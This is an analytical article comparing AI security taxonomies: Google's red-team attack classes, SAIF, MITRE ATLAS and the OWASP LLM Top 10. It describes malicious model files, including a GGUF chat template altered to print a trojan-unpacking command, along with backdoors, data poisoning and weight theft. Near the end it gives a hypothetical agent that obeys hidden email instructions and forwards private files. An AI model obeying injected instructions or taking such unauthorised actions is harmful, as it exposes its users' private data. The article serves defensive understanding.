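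In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious pickle-based models to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Their code opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had missed both, probably because the files used an unusual type of compression. The scanner also failed on broken files, and these were broken partway through. Python runs each instruction in a pickle file as it reads it, so the malicious code would run before the loading failed.

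Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved the scanner. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the technique. PyTorch, the standard software for such models, could not open them with its normal loading function. The case is good evidence that malicious files can get past a scanner, but not that anyone suffered harm.

### Defences against malicious models

The simplest defence against malicious code is a file format that does not contain instructions. Hugging Face released one in 2022, SafeTensors, which stores only the weights, but pickle has been slow to disappear. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure leaves out older models, so it suggests new projects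 are moving away from pickle but doesn't show how many people still load old files.

People who need pickle can use a restricted loader, which allows only a short list of approved functions. PyTorch now uses one by default. However, Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% contained a model the restricted loader would reject. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load.

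Scanners are more flexible but raise many false alarms. In Qin and colleagues' tests, the scanner that Hugging Face uses wrongly flagged 25.1% of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner, which follows what the instructions would do without running them, wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless models and caught all 92 malicious ones in a larger test. Those 92 included attacks the researchers had devised, so future attackers may be able to evade it.

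Attackers can also exploit safer file formats. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of about 3.27 million public repositories that found five malicious models. The main campaign used GGUF, a format that is supposed to hold only data. The attacker hid a Windows trojan at the end of the file, where it did nothing by itself. They later altered the chat template, text in the file that shapes every prompt, so that the model would print a command to unpack the trojan. The attack worked only if a person or an AI agent ran that command.

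The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads, and not everyone who downloads a model runs it, let alone runs a command it prints. The campaign is still a useful test of Google's categories because the attacker tampered with the model file, as in a backdoor, but controlled the model through its prompt without changing the weights.

Digital signatures let users check that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it. A provenance record describes where a model came from, including its training data and the code that produced it. Both make it harder to replace a trusted model with an altered copy. They are much less useful when the publisher is the attacker or has unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

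None of these measures reliably finds a trigger hidden in a model's weights, which are just numbers in any file format. Ordinary performance tests don't find it either. After initial training, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

### One backdoor, two routes

Google's two "Serendipity" examples show how closely data poisoning and backdoors overlap. In the first, which Google classes as a backdoor, a student fine-tunes the essay-grading model to reward the word "Serendipity". In the second, which Google classes as data poisoning, the attacker adds the word to all the top-graded essays in the training data, so the model learns to reward the word when the developer fine-tunes it.

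Both attacks can leave the model with the same backdoor, but Google's two classes distinguish how the backdoor got there, which affects how the developer can remove it. If the student altered the model, the developer can restore a clean copy. Retraining on the same data would bring the backdoor back if the attacker altered the essays. The poisoned essays might also be hard to spot, because they all deserve their grades.

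The classes overlap only partly. Poisoning can work without a trigger, as when Graf and colleagues shifted a model's general preference for one company. Malicious code in a pickle file can work without changing what the model has learned.

### Exfiltration: copying the weights

Copying a model's weights usually requires access to the company's internal systems. In Google's "Stealing the Model" example, the attacker gets this access by phishing an engineer at a competitor, then uses that access to reach one of the engineer's colleagues who can open the model's files.

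Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the owner's safety filters, fine-tune it for other purposes or calculate adversarial examples against it. The owner cannot switch off the stolen copy, and once copies are online there is no practical way to get them back.

Fabian and Crisp write that such attacks are already happening and link to news about the leak of Meta's LLaMA models. In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted them online. The leak shows how quickly a company can lose control of its weights, but it is weak evidence for Google's example because Meta had already given the files to outsiders.

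### Exfiltration: imitating the model

An attacker can imitate a model with only a paying customer's access. In "Model Inception", the attacker sets up a website that appears to offer the same service as a leading AI company. When a visitor asks something new, the site passes the question to the real service, returns the answer and saves both. Eventually the attacker has enough questions and answers to train their own model. The visitors provide a realistic mix of questions, which also makes the traffic harder to recognise as an attack.

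Fabian and Crisp say that, with enough pairs, the copy "will perform very similarly". This is most plausible for the kinds of questions visitors ask, because the saved answers contain little information about how the original would handle anything else.

For this technique, they link to Alpaca, a model that Stanford University researchers released in March 2023. The researchers used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. The process cost less than $600, partly because LLaMA had already learned to write from a huge amount of other text, so the examples only had to teach it to follow instructions.

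Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. US developers, including OpenAI, have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling their models.

Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Outsiders would need to know much more about DeepSeek's training data to judge how much it relied on American models.

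Google's term "exfiltration" fits this kind of dispute poorly because it groups buying a model's answers in breach of contract with breaking into a network. The two also need different defences. Tighter access controls can protect the weights, but a company that sells answers has to keep giving them to customers. It can limit how many questions each account asks and close suspicious accounts, though a determined competitor can spread its questions over many accounts.

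## How the list compares with SAIF's risks, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10

Google's six names are a list of attacks for a red team to simulate. Three other lists cover much of the same ground but count different things:

- The SAIF Risk Map, also from Google, lists risks, the controls that reduce each one and the people who should apply them.
- MITRE ATLAS catalogues the goals and methods of attackers, with case studies. MITRE is a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government.
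- The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks security risks in applications built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit foundation whose volunteers write security guidance.

The table matches each of Google's classes with the closest entries in the other lists, based on what the entries cover. The numbers are OWASP's 2026 ranks.

| Google's class | SAIF Risk Map | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP Top 10 |
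|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Prompt Injection | Prompt injection; jailbreaking | 1. Prompt Injection |
| Training data extraction | Sensitive Data Disclosure | Data leakage; membership inference | 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Backdooring the model | Model Source Tampering; Model Deployment Tampering; Data Poisoning | Manipulated models; malicious code in AI files | 4. Supply Chain; 5. Data and Model Poisoning |
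| Adversarial examples | Model Evasion | Craft Adversarial Data; Evade AI Model | No entry |
| Data poisoning | Data Poisoning | Training Data Poisoning | 5. Data and Model Poisoning |
| Exfiltration | Model Exfiltration; Model Reverse Engineering | Exfiltration, including Extract AI Model | 6. Unbounded Consumption (imitation only) |

### SAIF's 15 risks

Google's *Risks* defines the 15 risks on the SAIF map and assigns each to model creators (who train models), model consumers (who build products with them), or both. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, a guided tour, shows where each risk enters a system, where people can notice it and where they can reduce it. Prompt injection, for instance, enters with the model itself and becomes visible when people use the model. Developers can reduce the risk through training or by filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

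In the SAIF map, Google fixes the weakest class in the 2023 list, exfiltration, by splitting it in two. Model Exfiltration means taking the model, and Model Reverse Engineering means recreating it from its answers. Google's examples are the LLaMA leak and Alpaca respectively, both of which Fabian and Crisp put under exfiltration. Google also recommends different controls for the two risks.

SAIF's map divides backdoors among three risks. The student who fine-tunes the essay grader commits Model Source Tampering, which includes changes to the weights, while the attacker who alters the training essays commits Data Poisoning. Model Deployment Tampering covers attacks on the software that runs a finished model. Google also describes a backdoor that the 2023 report leaves out, in which the attacker alters the network's design, or architecture. Such a backdoor can survive full retraining, even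 on clean data.

The map covers malicious model files less well. Google makes only model creators responsible for preventing source tampering, but in the 2023 photo-rating example, the creator is the attacker and the victim is someone who downloads the model file.

Two of SAIF's risks could apply to the sentence about John Doe's absence from work, depending on how the model produced it. If the model learned about the job interview from John's emails, the leak is Sensitive Data Disclosure. If it guessed correctly, the risk is Inferred Sensitive Data, which Google says can still be a privacy incident. A wrong guess counts as a factual error. Sensitive Data Disclosure is broader than training data extraction because it includes leaks of users' chat histories and the developer's hidden instructions.

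Seven of the 15 risks have no counterpart among the six attacks:

- **Unauthorized Training Data:** the developer trains a model on data it has no right to use.
- **Excessive Data Handling:** an organisation collects, keeps or shares more user data than its policies allow.
- **Inferred Sensitive Data:** a model works out private facts that were not in its training data.
- **Denial of ML Service:** an attacker makes a model slow or unavailable.
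- **Insecure Integrated Component:** a plugin or other connected software has a flaw that attackers can use.
- **Insecure Model Output:** an application passes on what the model produces without checking it.
- **Rogue Actions:** an agent does something harmful, either by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it.

Some of these omissions are reasonable. An organisation can mishandle user data without any attacker, which leaves a red team nothing to simulate. The omission of denial of service is harder to explain. Google's selection rule would exclude flooding a service with requests, because traditional red teams already know that attack. But Google's map also describes "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. These would fit the rule because they exploit the model itself.

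In October 2025 Google announced SAIF 2.0, which added guidance on agents and a separate map of their risks. Under its principles, agents should have clearly identified human controllers and limited powers, and people should be able to observe their actions and plans. Google also donated the data behind the original risk map to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group it helped found in 2024.

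### ATLAS and its maturity grades

Fabian and Crisp cite ATLAS in their report. ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a joint project of MITRE, Microsoft and other organisations. Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, each a goal that an attacker pursues at some stage, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. ATLAS groups techniques, the methods for reaching those goals, under the tactics.

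Fourteen of the ATLAS tactics correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a surrogate model or making adversarial examples.

MITRE added four of ATLAS's 16 tactics after Google published its report: Privilege Escalation, Credential Access, Command and Control, and Lateral Movement. All four cover steps that an ordinary intruder takes inside a network. Google's list omits most of these steps, although Fabian's fictional exercise begins with a break-in that depends on them.

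Exfiltration is a tactic in ATLAS, while Google's other five classes correspond to techniques. The tactic is broader than Google's class because it covers stealing data from a network as well as taking a model. ATLAS separates Google's two kinds of backdoor by the attacker's goal. Manipulating a model falls under Persistence, which means keeping access after the victim restarts a system or changes its passwords. Putting malicious code in a model file falls under Execution, which means getting the attacker's code to run.

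ATLAS also gives each technique a maturity grade. Feasible means researchers have shown it can work, Demonstrated means someone has used it successfully in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and Realized means a real attacker has used it. These grades are a partial check on Google's claim that its six attacks are realistic.

ATLAS lists Training Data Poisoning, Extract AI Model and Evade AI Model as Realized, which supports Google's choice of data poisoning, model imitation and adversarial examples, at least as broad classes. But attacks that calculate gradients with full access to a model are only Demonstrated, and the would-be celebrity in the 2023 report uses that method. Real attackers may be evading models with cruder tricks, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found at Microsoft. Membership inference is only Feasible, which gives Google some justification for treating it as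 a step in another attack.

The grades depend on which cases MITRE has recorded, so they do not measure how difficult a technique is. Searching academic journals for a company's research is graded only Feasible, even though it requires no more than access to a library. A single real case can be enough for a grade of Realized, so that grade does not show how common a technique is. The grades also date from 2026, so they show that Google's forecast was plausible, but not what evidence Google had at the time.

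### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP published its first Top 10 for LLM Applications on 1 August 2023, less than two weeks after Google's report. The second edition followed in November 2024, under the title of the 2025 list, and the third in early August 2026. Half of the 2026 entries, as listed by SC Media, have no direct counterpart in Google's six:

- **Excessive Agency (3rd):** the application gives a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires.
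- **Misinformation (7th):** people or other software act on false output.
- **Hidden Context Exposure (8th):** outsiders learn instructions or tool descriptions intended only for the model.
- **Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (9th):** there are flaws in the search systems that find documents and add them to a model's prompt.
- **Improper Output Handling (10th):** the application sends the model's output to other software without proper checks.

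The ninth entry shows a gap in Google's definition of data poisoning. An attacker who plants a false document in a company's search system can change a model's answers without altering the model's training data. If the document contains instructions, this is a prompt attack. If it only contains a false fact, such as the wrong bank details for a supplier, none of Google's six attack types fits well.

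Model theft was the tenth entry in the first edition of OWASP's list. It now falls under Unbounded Consumption, the risk of letting people use a model without adequate limits. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers building a copy of a model from its answers, as well as "denial of wallet", which is running up the bill of a company that pays for each use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the 2026 entry still includes copying a model.

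OWASP's 2025 list combines denial of service and model theft in one entry, Unbounded Consumption, which makes sense because limits on use help against both. But stealing the weights in a break-in has no obvious place in that entry. It recommends access controls for stored models, yet all its examples of theft work by sending inputs to the model.

The 2026 list has no separate entry for adversarial examples. The omission mattered less when language models accepted only text, but the transfer attacks by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy fooled commercial models with altered images. OWASP defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, a definition that might cover those images.

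Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in the OWASP Top 10 in 2026. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations, so limiting requests is not enough. Cohen recommends a budget for each user and a limit on how many steps an agent can take. ATLAS also covers attacks on availability, under its Impact tactic, so Google's list is the only one of the four without a category for them.

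### Why prompt injection ranks first

The 2026 edition was the first to combine practitioners' votes with incident data. ReversingLabs, which interviewed the project's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that the team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Using automated classifiers, the team found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders did not want one year of noisy data to override the vote.

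Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by incidents alone. OWASP kept it in first place because of the vote, and argued that the incident count is low because companies work hard to defend against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

This argument could protect the ranking from almost any evidence. A high count would have confirmed that prompt injection was dangerous, and OWASP reads a low count as a sign that people are working hard to stop it. The voters may worry too much about attackers. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* makes a similar point about Misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data. Mend.io argues that security practitioners concentrate on attacks, while the most expensive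 failures in the record involve no attacker.

OWASP's explanation could still be right, and researchers could test it by comparing similar applications with good and poor defences. If defences are keeping the count down, the poorly defended applications should suffer far more successful injections. A total for the whole industry cannot show that difference. The databases may also miss many cases, because they mostly record flaws in particular software, while prompt injection exploits a weakness that language models share.

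Wilson's own comments complicate the argument, because he told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, much of the low count would have to be due to defences outside the models.

Laboratory tests are a better reason to take prompt injection seriously. Shi and colleagues found that attacks still often succeeded against Gemini 2.5 after Google had trained it to resist them. This result justifies a high rank, but it does not show that prompt injection causes more harm than every other risk on the list.

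### An agent that forwards private files

The differences between the lists matter most when a model can take actions. Suppose an AI agent manages someone's email and documents. A stranger sends an email with hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and forwards private files to the stranger.

In Google's taxonomy, this is a prompt attack. That term describes how the attacker gained control of the agent, but the list has no name for the unauthorised action that followed. Google uses "exfiltration" to mean taking a model, not files. Training data extraction does not fit either, because the agent opened the files when it received the email and may never have been trained on them. A developer who relied on the list might concentrate on teaching the model to ignore hidden instructions and overlook whether the agent should be able to forward the files at all.

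The SAIF map covers both the email, under Prompt Injection, and the forwarding, under Rogue Actions. For Rogue Actions, Google recommends limiting the agent's permissions, giving the user control over what it does and checking its output. Google assigns those controls to the company that builds the product, which can apply them without retraining the model.

ATLAS breaks the attack into steps. The attacker uses prompt injection to control the agent, then has it gather the files (Collection) and send them out (Exfiltration). This helps an investigator because each step is a separate chance to notice or stop the attack. MITRE also warns that agents are attractive targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

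The attack involves Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Sensitive Information Disclosure in the OWASP list. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains Excessive Agency with a similar example, an assistant that should only summarise email but can also send it. The ability to send is excessive functionality. If the assistant can send email as any user, it has excessive permissions, and if it can send without asking, it has excessive autonomy.

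Removing the ability to send would solve the problem for an assistant that only summarises. An agent that has to write to people needs another safeguard, such as asking the user before it sends files to a new address. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...*, reports similar advice from Wilson, who wants human approval for actions that are hard to reverse and a policy check between the model and the systems it controls. In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which covers models that use tools and remember earlier sessions.

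Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects to giving agents less freedom. He told ReversingLabs that restricting an AI system makes it worse at finding and repairing its own security flaws. That may be a drawback for an agent that maintains software, but barring an email assistant from sending private files to strangers wouldn't stop it from repairing itself.

### Methods, results and goals

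The six names also describe different kinds of things. Prompt attacks, adversarial examples and data poisoning are methods. A backdoor is a result, and data poisoning is one way to produce it. Training data extraction and exfiltration are closer to goals, which an attacker can reach in several ways. A single attack can therefore belong to two or three classes, so a company that sorted its incidents by class would count some of them more than once.

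OWASP tried to separate these roles in a diagram for its 2026 edition. Eric's blog post *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (2026) describes three rings: ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that make an attack worse in the middle, and the resulting harms at the centre. Excessive Agency is in the middle ring because it can turn a successful injection into a damaging action. But it can also be where an attack starts, such as when an agent uses a tool that an attacker has compromised. OWASP gives all four entries in the middle ring dashed borders to show that they can belong to more than one ring.

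In Google's defence, a red team needs a short list of exercises more than a complete classification. Fabian's team starts with a scenario that specifies the attacker's goal, so it can practise stealing private files even though no class has that name. Overlap between classes is also fairly harmless in an exercise, because a team that poisons training data to create a backdoor practises both attacks and doesn't have to decide which class the exercise belongs to.

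This defence works for a red team that writes its own scenarios, but less well for a company that uses the six names as a checklist before releasing an agent, because nothing on the list would prompt the company to check the agent's permissions.
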